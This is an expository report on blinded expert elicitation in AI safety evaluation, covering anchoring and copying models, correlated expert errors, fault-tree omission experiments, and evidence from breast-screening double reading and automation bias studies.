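# Blinded Expert Elicitation in Safety Evaluation

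## What blinding an expert means and what it protects

Blinded expert elicitation means asking outside specialists for their judgement on a question without telling them what the people asking already believe about it. In AI evaluation, the people asking are usually a safety team that has to decide whether a system is safe enough to release.

Suppose a safety team has spent two months evaluating a new AI agent. It has listed fourteen hazards, given each a rough probability, and concluded that the risk is low and the agent can be released with monitoring. The team sends all this to ten specialists in security, biology and fraud and asks for a review. Nine reply that they broadly agree. Their agreement is a good deal weaker as evidence because every specialist read the team's conclusion before forming a view.

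More teams will soon be in this position. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to NPR, outsiders can think of new ways to probe a system because they bring specialised knowledge and a different perspective. A reviewer who starts from the team's list still has the specialised knowledge but may lose some of the different perspective. Few researchers have directly tested how much is lost in AI safety evaluation, and most of the measurements come from other fields.

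### What experts can see before they judge

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgements on a question that data alone do not settle. Health economists use it to assess a new treatment before good long-term evidence exists. Experts state their beliefs as numbers with ranges, which the analysts feed into a model. In *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) compared sixteen sets of elicitation guidelines and found full agreement on only six points. These include using five to ten experts, asking them for reasons, and combining their answers only after collecting them. The six points do not include hiding the analysts' own conclusions from the experts. Bojke and colleagues also found that the recommendations for almost every choice of method lacked experimental evidence.

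An expert can receive three kinds of material before making a judgement: task information, the team's prior conclusions, and the other experts' answers. Task information consists of facts about the system and the question, such as which tools the agent can call, who will use it, and what it did in testing. The team's prior conclusions are its list of hazards, its estimates and its verdict. A team can supply or withhold each kind separately, and treating them as one package causes a good deal of confusion.

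In this report, a blinded expert gives a judgement before seeing the team's prior conclusions, while an informed expert sees them first. Blinded experts can have any amount of information about the task, and they usually need a lot. An expert who doesn't know what tools an agent has, for example, will end up guessing about agents in general. Blinding can also be temporary, as in a procedure called "commit, then reveal", where experts record a judgement and then see the team's conclusions.

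The line between task information and conclusions is not always clear. Asking an expert "How likely is the agent to leak customer records?" reveals that the team is thinking about leaks. Showing the expert twenty log excerpts that the team picked because it found them alarming has much the same effect.

### Other practices that go by the name "blind"

In a Delphi study, which surveys experts in repeated rounds, panel anonymity means that each expert sees a summary of the group's answers without learning who gave which. This keeps a junior panellist from deferring to a famous one, but every panellist may still have read the organisers' own estimate at the start of the survey.

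Blind grading hides where an answer came from. For example, a grader scores laboratory plans without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one, so that enthusiasm or distaste for AI can't sway the marks. A similar method appears in human uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI model improves people's performance at a task. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed sixteen practitioners about the difficulties of such studies. Researchers often cannot blind participants, who know when they are talking to a chatbot, so the interviewees discussed blinding the outcome assessors or the analysts as a partial remedy. A blinded assessor may still know what result the researchers expect.

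Testers can also work without knowing which system they are testing, as when visitors to a website choose the better of two replies from unnamed chatbots. This prevents a brand's reputation from influencing their judgments, but a list of suspected failures in their instructions still can.

The most prominent recent use of "blind" is even further from blinding an expert. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. This is meant to prevent contamination. If test questions leak into a model's training, a high score no longer shows much about the model's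 real abilities or safety.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two parties can run a test without revealing their secrets to each other. Both load their secrets into a secure enclave, a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the cloud provider cannot read it. Before sending anything, each party checks a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software. Each then approves the other's code, parts of which may stay hidden, and the enclave runs the test and releases the result. The pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite against unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers topics including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. A second test, with Singapore's AI safety institute, used private prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context. Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the secrecy. The evaluator could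 not inspect all of the code that ran the model, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software.

Staff of AVERI, a non-profit evaluation institute, marked the AILuminate outputs, and AVERI representatives had also sat in the working groups that wrote the benchmark's hazards and violation criteria. This is reasonable when the aim is to keep test questions secret, but the design does not withhold prior conclusions from the people who judge the outputs. The US standards agency NIST uses "blind" in a similar way. Its evaluation programme, which MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes, tests models on "blind datasets" so that the test data stay out of training.

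### Why agreement can mislead

Agreement among experts is evidence for a claim only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. If the ten specialists would have endorsed "low risk" however risky the agent was, their endorsement is no evidence that the risk is low.

Seeing the team's verdict gives experts reasons to agree with it besides their own assessment of the system. One may defer to people who have spent two months with the system, and another may be in a hurry. Such agreement depends on what the team believes, so the team would receive it even if the verdict were wrong. Withholding the verdict prevents this, because experts can't repeat a conclusion they haven't seen. Any remaining agreement depends on the system and on the experts' own background and assumptions.

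An expert who has seen a competent team's estimate should give it some weight, because it is evidence, and may well come closer to the truth than a blinded expert would. But the expert's answer then partly repeats the team's opinion, so the team should not count it as an independent second opinion. Blinding protects the value of the expert's answer to someone who already has the team's.

Some of this influence is involuntary. In anchoring, a number or answer that people have already seen pulls their later judgement toward it. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1974, two psychologists spun a wheel of fortune that always stopped at 10 or 65 in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw 10 and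 45% among those who saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring. Some think people start from the number and adjust too little. Others think that considering the number brings to mind facts that fit it. The second mechanism would be the bigger problem in a safety review, because a specialist who has just read "low risk" might then recall mainly the reasons why the risk is low. A few later experiments with visibly random numbers failed to reproduce the effect, so the wheel experiment may not be the strongest evidence. In any case, a team's estimate is a different sort of anchor, because it is relevant and comes from people who know the system.

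### An expert who sometimes copies

A small calculation shows how much damage copying can do. Suppose the team believes one item on its list is a real hazard. A reader who has already accounted for the team's view still thinks there is a 50% chance that it is, and asks an expert.

This expert says "hazard" with probability 0.8 if the hazard is real and 0.3 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, that answer multiplies the odds that the hazard is real by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Even odds become about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.

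Now let the expert see the team's yes first, copy it half the time, and judge as before the other half. The chance of a yes is then:

- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 if the hazard is real
- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it is not

The ratio falls to about 1.4, and a yes moves even odds only to 58%.

Unlike a yes, a no from the copying expert is as informative as one from the blinded expert. The copying expert says no only when not copying, with probability 0.10 if the hazard is real and 0.35 if it is not. The blinded expert's probabilities are 0.20 and 0.70, which have the same ratio, so a no from either expert lowers the probability that the hazard is real to 22%. But the copying expert says no half as often, whether or not the hazard is real.

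| How often the expert copies | A yes moves 50% to | A no moves 50% to | How often the expert says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 73% | 22% | 45% |
| A quarter of the time | 64% | 22% | 34% |
| Half the time | 58% | 22% | 23% |
| Three quarters of the time | 54% | 22% | 11% |
| Always | 50% | no such answer | 0% |

In this model, then, a team should give full weight to an informed expert's dissent, and the loss comes from objections that informed experts never raise.

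The same arithmetic applies when the team has decided that something is not a hazard and the expert copies that answer half the time. This case is more dangerous. A blinded expert's no would lower the probability of a hazard from 50% to 22%, but the copying expert's no lowers it only to 41%. A team that treats the copying expert's no as a blinded one will think it has nearly ruled out a hazard whose probability has barely fallen.

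The model assumes that an expert copies the client's view completely or not at all, whereas an anchored expert more likely shifts an estimate part of the way. Some experts lean against a client's view rather than towards it. In practice, nobody knows the copying rate, and a copied yes looks exactly like a considered one. The model also cannot capture the omission effect, the tendency of people who see a list of hazards to underrate what it leaves out, because the expert answers about a single item that the team supplied.

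Perhaps the biggest omission is that reading the team's work might improve the expert's judgement, since the team may have noticed something in the logs that an outsider would miss. But even perfect judgement would not make up for copying the team half the time. Such an expert would say yes to every real hazard and to half of the false ones, so a yes would raise the probability of a real hazard from 50% to 67%, compared with 73% for a yes from the fallible expert who saw nothing. A no from the perfect expert would rule the hazard out. If reading the team's reasoning improves the expert's judgement without leading to any copying, then blinding makes that judgement worse.

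### Shared background, and how many experts ten experts are worth

If all ten specialists were blinded and independent, and all ten said yes, the odds would be about 18,000 to 1. If each copied half the time, they would be about 26 to 1. The first figure is not credible, because the specialists probably trained in the same few departments as the team, read the same papers and absorbed the same assumptions. They can therefore make the team's mistakes without seeing its report, which is the most serious objection to blinding.

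Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modeled mathematically how experts' opinions become correlated. In their model, each expert forms an opinion as a weighted average of the available cues, such as medical test results, plus some random error. Correlation between the cues is central, because when the cues move together, even experts who weigh them quite differently reach similar answers without any contact with each other. Contact also adds to the overlap. Broomell and Budescu quote an earlier author whose list of sources of correlation includes common data, similar training, and direct observation of other experts' opinions.

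There is a standard way to express the loss. Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity, their errors are equally large, and any two experts' errors have correlation r. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n. With correlated errors the variance of the average is larger than that by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The group is therefore as precise as a smaller number of independent experts:

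effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten experts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.3 give the same precision as 10/3.7, or 2.7, independent experts. A hundred are equivalent to 3.3, and adding more can never raise the equivalent number above 1/r. The result goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), in which Clemen and Winkler studied sources whose estimation errors follow a joint normal distribution and noted that the upper bounds on precision tend to be low.

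Nobody seems to know what r is for a panel of human safety specialists. Outside AI, Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five facts. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The correlations range from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. These figures cannot be used directly in a formula about errors, because they are correlations between forecasts, and good forecasters agree partly because they are right.

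Correlations between errors are easier to measure when the judges are language models, because researchers can run them on thousands of questions with known answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges, made from five models with two prompting styles each, pick the better of two responses. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies were right about 92% of the time on the same questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine models from seven families judging whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, with a ceiling of about 2.6. When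 all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

These judges voted separately, so copying cannot explain the errors they shared. This is a nearly pure case of the background objection, although neither paper identifies the cause and language models are an imperfect stand-in for human specialists. Hossain and colleagues also caution that the effective number measures lost information and does not mean that three or four judges could have replaced the ten.

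In the copying example, blinding still helps when experts share a background. Suppose the team is as accurate as the experts, and that background alone gives any two of them, team included, an error correlation of 0.3. If each expert also copies the team half the time, the correlation between experts rises to about 0.48, and ten experts are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. Blinding removes the copying and brings that number back up to 2.7, a modest gain.

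Choosing specialists from more varied backgrounds also helps. With a correlation of 0.1, a blinded panel of them would be worth 5.3 independent experts. If they copied the verdict half the time, that would drop to 2.5, slightly below the blinded like-minded panel. The inputs are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. Showing a diverse panel the verdict loses most of the benefit of its diversity. Hossain and colleagues saw the benefit of variety among their AI judges. Six strong models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker ones, which made different errors, raised the figure to 3.8.

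## The fault tree experiments: what a supplied list hides

An expert who reads a team's hazard list can agree with every item for good reasons and still overlook what the team left out. The evidence for this omission effect comes from psychology and engineering, not from AI evaluation, and the best-known measurements are from 1970s experiments about cars that won't start.

### A car that fails to start

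A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. The failure goes at the top, its possible causes branch out below it, and the causes of those causes branch out further down. Engineers use an OR gate where any one of several causes is enough, and an AND gate where several things must go wrong together. If the causes under an OR gate are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the probability of the failure is

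1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

When faults are rare, the probability of a system failure is close to the sum of the probabilities of its possible causes. An engineer who forgets a cause in effect gives it a probability of zero, so the total is too low even though the arithmetic looks correct.

The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study relied on fault trees, and critics suspected that these left out important routes to an accident. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together.

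Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when a tree is missing branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the instructions and the main results. The full tree, for the event "a car fails to start", had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". One group of college students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed.

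Everyone estimated, out of every 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, how many delays came from each branch. The instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility, which was why the tree had a catch-all.

If people allow for what is missing, the catch-all should increase by the total that the full-tree group gave to the deleted branches. The experimenters also tested professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

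| Who saw a shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have been | What they gave it | Share of the missing probability that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

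The 29 students answered almost exactly as if the missing branches did not exist. Deleting the same three branches from the full-tree answers and scaling the rest up to total 100% gives 43% for the battery, 32% for fuel, 12% for engine problems and 13% for everything else. The students' actual answers were 43%, 31%, 12% and 14%.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, but the mechanics did a little better than that suggests. Given the same shortened tree, they moved 41% of the missing probability to the catch-all, while the students moved 16%. The mechanics still gave the catch-all only half of what it should have had. The samples were also tiny, and the benchmark for the mechanics comes from 13 other mechanics who saw the full tree.

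"Should" here means consistent with what other people said when they saw the full tree, and those people may themselves have been wrong about real breakdowns. The experiment shows that the choice of list changed people's answers a great deal, but it can't show which answers were closer to the truth.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. This may be the more worrying result for a safety team, because a reviewer who reads an incomplete list may underrate the leftover category and also think the whole system is safer.

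Adding detail to the branches made little difference. People who saw only a branch's name could estimate fairly well how troublesome it would look when spelled out. Splitting a branch in two mattered more. People attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when it was shown as two branches instead of one. A team that lists five kinds of misuse but puts all loss of control on one line could therefore unintentionally make misuse look more important to its reviewers.

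### Why the catch-all stays too small

Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and blinding would remove some of these causes and leave others in place.

One explanation is availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The words "fuel system" bring an empty tank to mind, while "all other problems" brings up nothing specific. Another is ambiguity. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter could belong to either the battery branch or the starting branch, so if the starting branch is removed, people may reasonably file the cable under "battery" without having forgotten anything. A third is credibility. The instructions introduced the named branches as "major deficiencies", and a reader who trusts whoever drew the tree might infer that anything left out must be minor.

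Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate the effects of credibility, availability and ambiguity. To test credibility, they varied how believable the story behind the tree was. To isolate availability, they separately observed how people generated the causes of a fault. To assess ambiguity, they observed how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it whenever the designer of a tree could not make the causes or categories clear. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though the subjects had definite ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like.

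Fox and Clemen later proposed a different mechanism in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggested that people start by giving every listed category an equal share, then adjust too little towards what they believe. This fits the result about splitting branches well, because a branch split in two starts with two shares. They also argued that the earlier explanations cannot fully account for how categories affect people's estimates.

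Equal shares can't fully explain the car experiment either. A shortened tree has four branches, so each would start at 25%. Someone who started there and adjusted part of the way towards 47% would give the catch-all between 25% and 47%, but all three groups in the table gave it less than 25%. Unless the full-tree answers were far from people's real beliefs, something else also lowered the estimates, and availability is the obvious candidate.

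Blinding addresses the part of the availability problem that comes from the team's list, since an expert who hasn't seen the list can't be influenced by its items. But everyone's memory has its own biases. Slovic and colleagues report that people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many. People's estimates tracked newspaper coverage, and two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States covered causes of death in almost the same proportions. Readers who had never met could therefore have picked up the same distorted picture, which is another example of the shared background problem.

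Blinding helps less with ambiguity. A blinded expert cannot misread the team's categories, but someone must later decide whether the expert's "credential theft" is the same hazard as the team's "account compromise". Clear definitions address that problem. The tendency to spread probability equally across listed categories would also persist if the team hid its estimates but asked the expert to divide probability among the team's own categories.

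Of the possible causes, blinding would most completely remove trust in the list's author, but that trust had no effect in Russo and Kolzow's experiment. The result may not carry over to a safety review. The experiment used a cover story about a car diagram, while a safety reviewer reads a report by specialists who have spent two months with the system and are paying for the review.

Expertise helps only partly. Fox and Clemen found that the tendency towards equal shares weakened as people knew more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Ofir's *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that more knowledgeable people allowed for missing branches better than less knowledgeable people did, but still not fully. Both results are consistent with the mechanics' numbers.

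### Engineers who copy a flawed example

The car experiments measured how much probability people gave to unnamed causes, but a safety team mostly wants its experts to name hazards it hasn't thought of. Research on design fixation, the tendency of designers to reproduce features of an example they have seen, is closer to that task because it examines what people produce.

In experiments published in 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering students to solve problems such as designing a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them a flawed example. The instructions for the cup ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the example had them. Students who saw the example produced about as many designs as those who didn't, but their designs more often included the forbidden features. In a separate test, practising engineers also borrowed from an example.

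Later work has mostly supported the effect in engineering. In a 2010 experiment, university teachers of engineering design also copied from an example and only partly noticed it. But the effect varies by profession. A 1996 comparison found it in mechanical engineers but much less in industrial designers, who seemed more intent on being different.

Drawing a cup is quite different from finding hazards in an AI agent. The failure of the explicit instruction is probably the finding that carries over best. Students reproduced features they had just been told in writing not to use, so telling reviewers to "think beyond our list" may not achieve much. The warning about incomplete categories in the car experiment also had little effect. *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (Decisions and Designs, 1977), which summarises the research programme that included the fault tree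 studies, reports that explaining the bias to people estimating causes of death had little effect either.

### "Is anything missing?" is a weak test

Suppose the team with fourteen hazards shows its list to a specialist, who says nothing is missing. The team can't tell whether the list is complete or whether reading it made the missing hazards harder to think of. The students gave the catch-all 8% when the tree was full and only 14% when it lacked branches worth 39%. A team that received either figure from a reviewer would probably conclude that its list was nearly complete.

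Other experiments also give reason to expect a poor search. Decisions and Designs describes experiments in which people stopped looking for explanations of an event once they had a plausible one, and treated further causes as superfluous. A reviewer who already has fourteen good hazards may stop for the same reason. Memory researchers have also found that, after studying a list of words, people who are shown some of them again often recall fewer of the rest than people who are shown none.

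If the team instead asks for a list from scratch and a specialist comes back with nothing new, that is better evidence that the team's list is complete, because the specialist searched without seeing it. The specialist's list is also evidence about the fourteen items, since a hazard on both lists has support from someone who didn't copy it. A reviewer who answers "nothing is missing" gives no such support. AI risk surveys that hand experts a fixed list of risks have the same weakness.

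This argument is an inference from related experiments, which did not compare the two questions in a safety review. Some evidence also suggests that making people produce long lists can backfire. In one of Ofir's experiments, people who had to generate more reasons for a failure gave the catch-all a smaller share than those who generated fewer. They found the task hard, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. Further experiments suggested that this mainly affects people who know little about the subject, while knowledgeable people go by the reasons they recall. In the 1977 progress report, exhaustive listing improved people's estimates of how large a category was in one task and made no difference in another. So a team should ask specialists for hazards, and be wary of taking difficulty in reaching a quota as a sign that few hazards remain.

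### The case for checklists

An expert who starts from a blank page will forget some hazards, including ones that everyone in the field knows about, and forgetting those could be worse than missing an exotic one. The car experiment suggests that a list can help experts remember such hazards. Students attributed 39% of all failures to the starting, ignition and mischief branches when they saw them named, and almost none when they didn't.

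The best-known evidence from practice comes from surgery. In a before-and-after study published in 2009, deaths after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% at eight hospitals around the world that introduced a short safety checklist. A later study of hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall. Neither result applies directly to a team asking outsiders for unknown hazards, because a surgical checklist reminds people to carry out steps they already know are necessary.

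Medical diagnosis is closer to that problem. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, gave 90 advanced medical students six simulated patients. Some students had a list of 17 possible diagnoses for the patient's main complaint, and others were only told to write down the diagnoses they were considering. The list's benefit depended on whether it included the correct diagnosis.

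In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists diagnosed mental disorders from written cases. Checklists could improve their accuracy and helped them avoid false diagnoses, but could also lead them to miss more real disorders while making them more confident in their decisions. For a safety team, missing a real hazard with greater confidence is the worst of these outcomes. The checklists were made for the study, so others might work better.

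A checklist is therefore most useful for reviewing known hazards and least useful for finding out whether the list is complete. A team that wants to do both can ask experts to list hazards themselves before giving them the checklist.

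## Breast screening: second readers who could and could not see the first decision

The car and design experiments were small, and most of their subjects were students. Breast screening provides far more data on working specialists, some of whom could see a colleague's decision on a case before making their own.

### Two readers and an arbiter

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two specialists examine every woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts). Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer. When the two readers disagree, many programmes use arbitration, in which a third reader or a small group makes the final decision.

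In England, the screening software can either show the second reader the first reader's decision or hide it. A second reader who sees it is an informed expert, and the first decision is the prior conclusion. Hiding it removes no task information, because both readers have the same images. Prior conclusions and task information can rarely be separated this cleanly outside laboratory experiments. Further tests and follow-up eventually reveal most of the cancers, whereas a forensic laboratory that checks a match in a real case may never learn whether the match was correct. However, the task is narrower than a safety review, because readers answer a yes-or-no question about an image and don't have to think of new diseases.

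### What the first decision changed

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English screening centres. For 34.2% of the women, the software showed the second reader only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. These second readers could still have checked the paper notes, but few would have had the time.

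When the first reader recalled a woman, blinded second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases, and those who could see the first decision disagreed in 33.0%. When the first reader did not recall a woman, second readers recalled her in about 1.7% of cases, whether or not they were blinded.

In terms of the earlier copying example, informed second readers behaved as if they copied about one in seven recalls and almost no decisions not to recall, and judged the rest for themselves. But the records contain only decisions, so many readers may have leaned slightly towards the first opinion without copying it outright.

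Cooper and colleagues do not explain why only recalls swayed the second reader. One plausible reason is that first readers recall only about one woman in twenty, so a recall suggests there may be something to find, whereas the second reader already expects a decision not to recall. Overruling a colleague who suspects cancer may also feel riskier than adding a suspicion of one's own.

The final results, after arbitration, were:

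| Measure | Second reader blinded | Second reader informed |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled, per 1,000 screened | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 screened | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Recalled women without a detected cancer, per 1,000 screened | 30.8 | 33.0 |
| Positive predictive value | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening catches, counting a cancer as missed if it is found within three years of a clear result. The differences in recalls and positive predictive value are too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the differences in cancer detection and sensitivity could be. Fewer women had false alarms where second readers were blinded, and there was no sign that screening missed more cancers.

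Arbitration probably accounts for much of this. Of every 1,000 women the first reader recalled, the second reader disputed 386 recalls when blinded and 330 when informed. If the second reader copies a recall, the two readers appear to agree, so the case usually doesn't reach the arbiter, who might have overturned the recall. Some centres sent even agreed recalls to arbitration, which would have weakened the effect.

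### Differences between the centres

In 23 centres nearly all second readers were informed, in 14 nearly all were blinded, and six had a mixture. The centres were not randomly assigned to blinding, so those that used it might also have had more experienced readers or screened a different population.

The first readers' decisions suggest that something like this was happening. First readers decide before there is a second opinion to copy, yet they recalled 5.09% of women where the second reader was blinded and 5.35% where the second reader was informed. That difference is more than half the size of the difference between the second readers, who recalled 4.73% when blinded and 5.18% when informed. Cooper and colleagues point out that first readers may also act differently when they know a colleague will see their decision. If so, part of the difference between first readers would be an effect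 of blinding.

The researchers tried to account for differences between centres in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for centre, reader, age and screening history, the odds of recall were still about 13% lower with blinding for a typical woman who had attended before. In the six mixed centres, which screened 179,573 women, the odds were about 12% lower with blinding. Differences between centres therefore can't easily explain the whole result. But readers could change the setting themselves, so blinded and informed readings within a centre may also have differed in other ways.

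The evidence that second readers followed the first reader is stronger than the evidence that blinding improved the final results. The informed readers did not recall more of the women whom the first reader had passed, as they should have if they worked at centres where everyone was quick to recall.

In a Scottish study, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) examined 83,265 cases read by 11 people. The second reader was initially blinded to the first reader's opinion but could choose to see it. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less. For four of the ten readers with enough data, agreement with the same partners changed significantly depending on who read first, which shared training alone would not explain.

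The records did not show which second readers had looked at the first decision. De Vries and colleagues found no link between agreement within pairs of readers and the rates of recall or cancer detection, although some pairs had read too few cases for a reliable estimate. Optional blinding may still be least effective for the people most inclined to defer.

### What happens after a disagreement

Cooper and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Klompenhouwer and others of a Dutch programme that had no arbitration and recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. Sensitivity was 83% with blinded second readers and 76% with informed ones. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 screens with blinding. But false alarms rose from 22 to 26 per 1,000, and needle biopsies that found nothing malignant rose from about 6 to 8.5 per 1,000.

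Under this rule, if the first reader recalls a woman, she will come back whatever the second reader decides, so the second reader can change the outcome only for women whom the first reader passed. If blinding caused the Dutch gain, it was probably because second readers flagged more of these women when they didn't know a colleague had passed them. English second readers showed no such effect, so the two countries' results are not fully consistent.

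The Dutch researchers also had a third reader judge the disputed cases afterwards, to estimate the effect of arbitration. With arbitration, blinded reading led to slightly fewer recalls than informed reading (2.2% against 2.3%), whereas without arbitration it had led to more. Arbitration also lowered sensitivity, from 83% to 76% for blinded reading and from 76% to 73% for informed reading, because the third reader dismissed some real cancers along with the false alarms.

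*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed a larger Dutch series of 99,013 screens, without arbitration between the readers. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 and found 82 more cancers. That is about 6.5 false alarms for each additional cancer, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first readers found. The additional invasive cancers were also more often of the lowest grade, and some might never have caused harm.

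No second reader in the series could see the first reader's decision, so the series measures the value of a blinded second reader but can't show how much of that value comes from blinding. The blinding was also incomplete. The two radiologists couldn't see each other's opinions, but both could see whether the radiographer who took the images would have recalled the woman.

Reviewing disagreements between independent readers can discard many correct findings. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (2009), Duijm, Louwman and colleagues had radiographers read 106,093 mammograms in addition to the usual two radiologists, who did not know what the radiographers had decided. The radiographers flagged 713 cases that the radiologists had passed. Two radiologists then reviewed these cases, knowing what the radiographers had seen, and recalled 122 women, finding 36 cancers. The review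 spared 563 women unnecessary tests, but it missed 28 of the 64 cancers that only the radiographers had flagged.

A safety team faces the same choice when one blinded expert names a hazard that nobody else has. If the team investigates every such hazard, it will catch more real ones but waste more effort. The main danger is then that an expert copies the team's view that something is harmless. If someone reviews disputed hazards first, it also matters whether experts copy the team's view that something is hazardous, because a doubtful hazard that everyone appears to accept won't be reviewed. A team that does this review itself brings back its prior conclusions and may dismiss what the blinded experts found.

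### When an AI system gives the first opinion

Since 2023, several groups have studied radiologists who see an AI system's suggestion before or while they judge. These experiments resemble a review that begins with someone else's verdict, although they study AI as a medical adviser and do not test how experts evaluate the safety of AI.

In one of these experiments, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

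| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the researchers did not test the radiologists without the suggestions. Some of the errors might have happened anyway, so the drop does not isolate the influence of the suggestions.

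In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten English screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience judged 60 cases unaided, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, however, the readers did better than they had unaided, correctly passing 39% instead of 21%. The tool attached a suspicion score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the highest score was 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did so with the AI. Practice could also have made readers less quick to recall patients, since the unaided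 round always came first.

A Swedish experiment followed the same pattern. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), by Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, compared readings of 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, before and after the readers saw AI advice. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, rose from 67% to 86%. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so the readers moved towards it on both measures. After seeing the advice, they found 16 cancers they had previously missed but missed 39 they had previously found.

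In both experiments, an AI system's failure to raise an alarm influenced readers, whereas a human colleague's decision not to recall had no visible influence in England. The high number of cancers in the tests may partly explain this difference. In ordinary screening, the first reader gives nearly every woman a clear result, so the second reader learns little from seeing one more.

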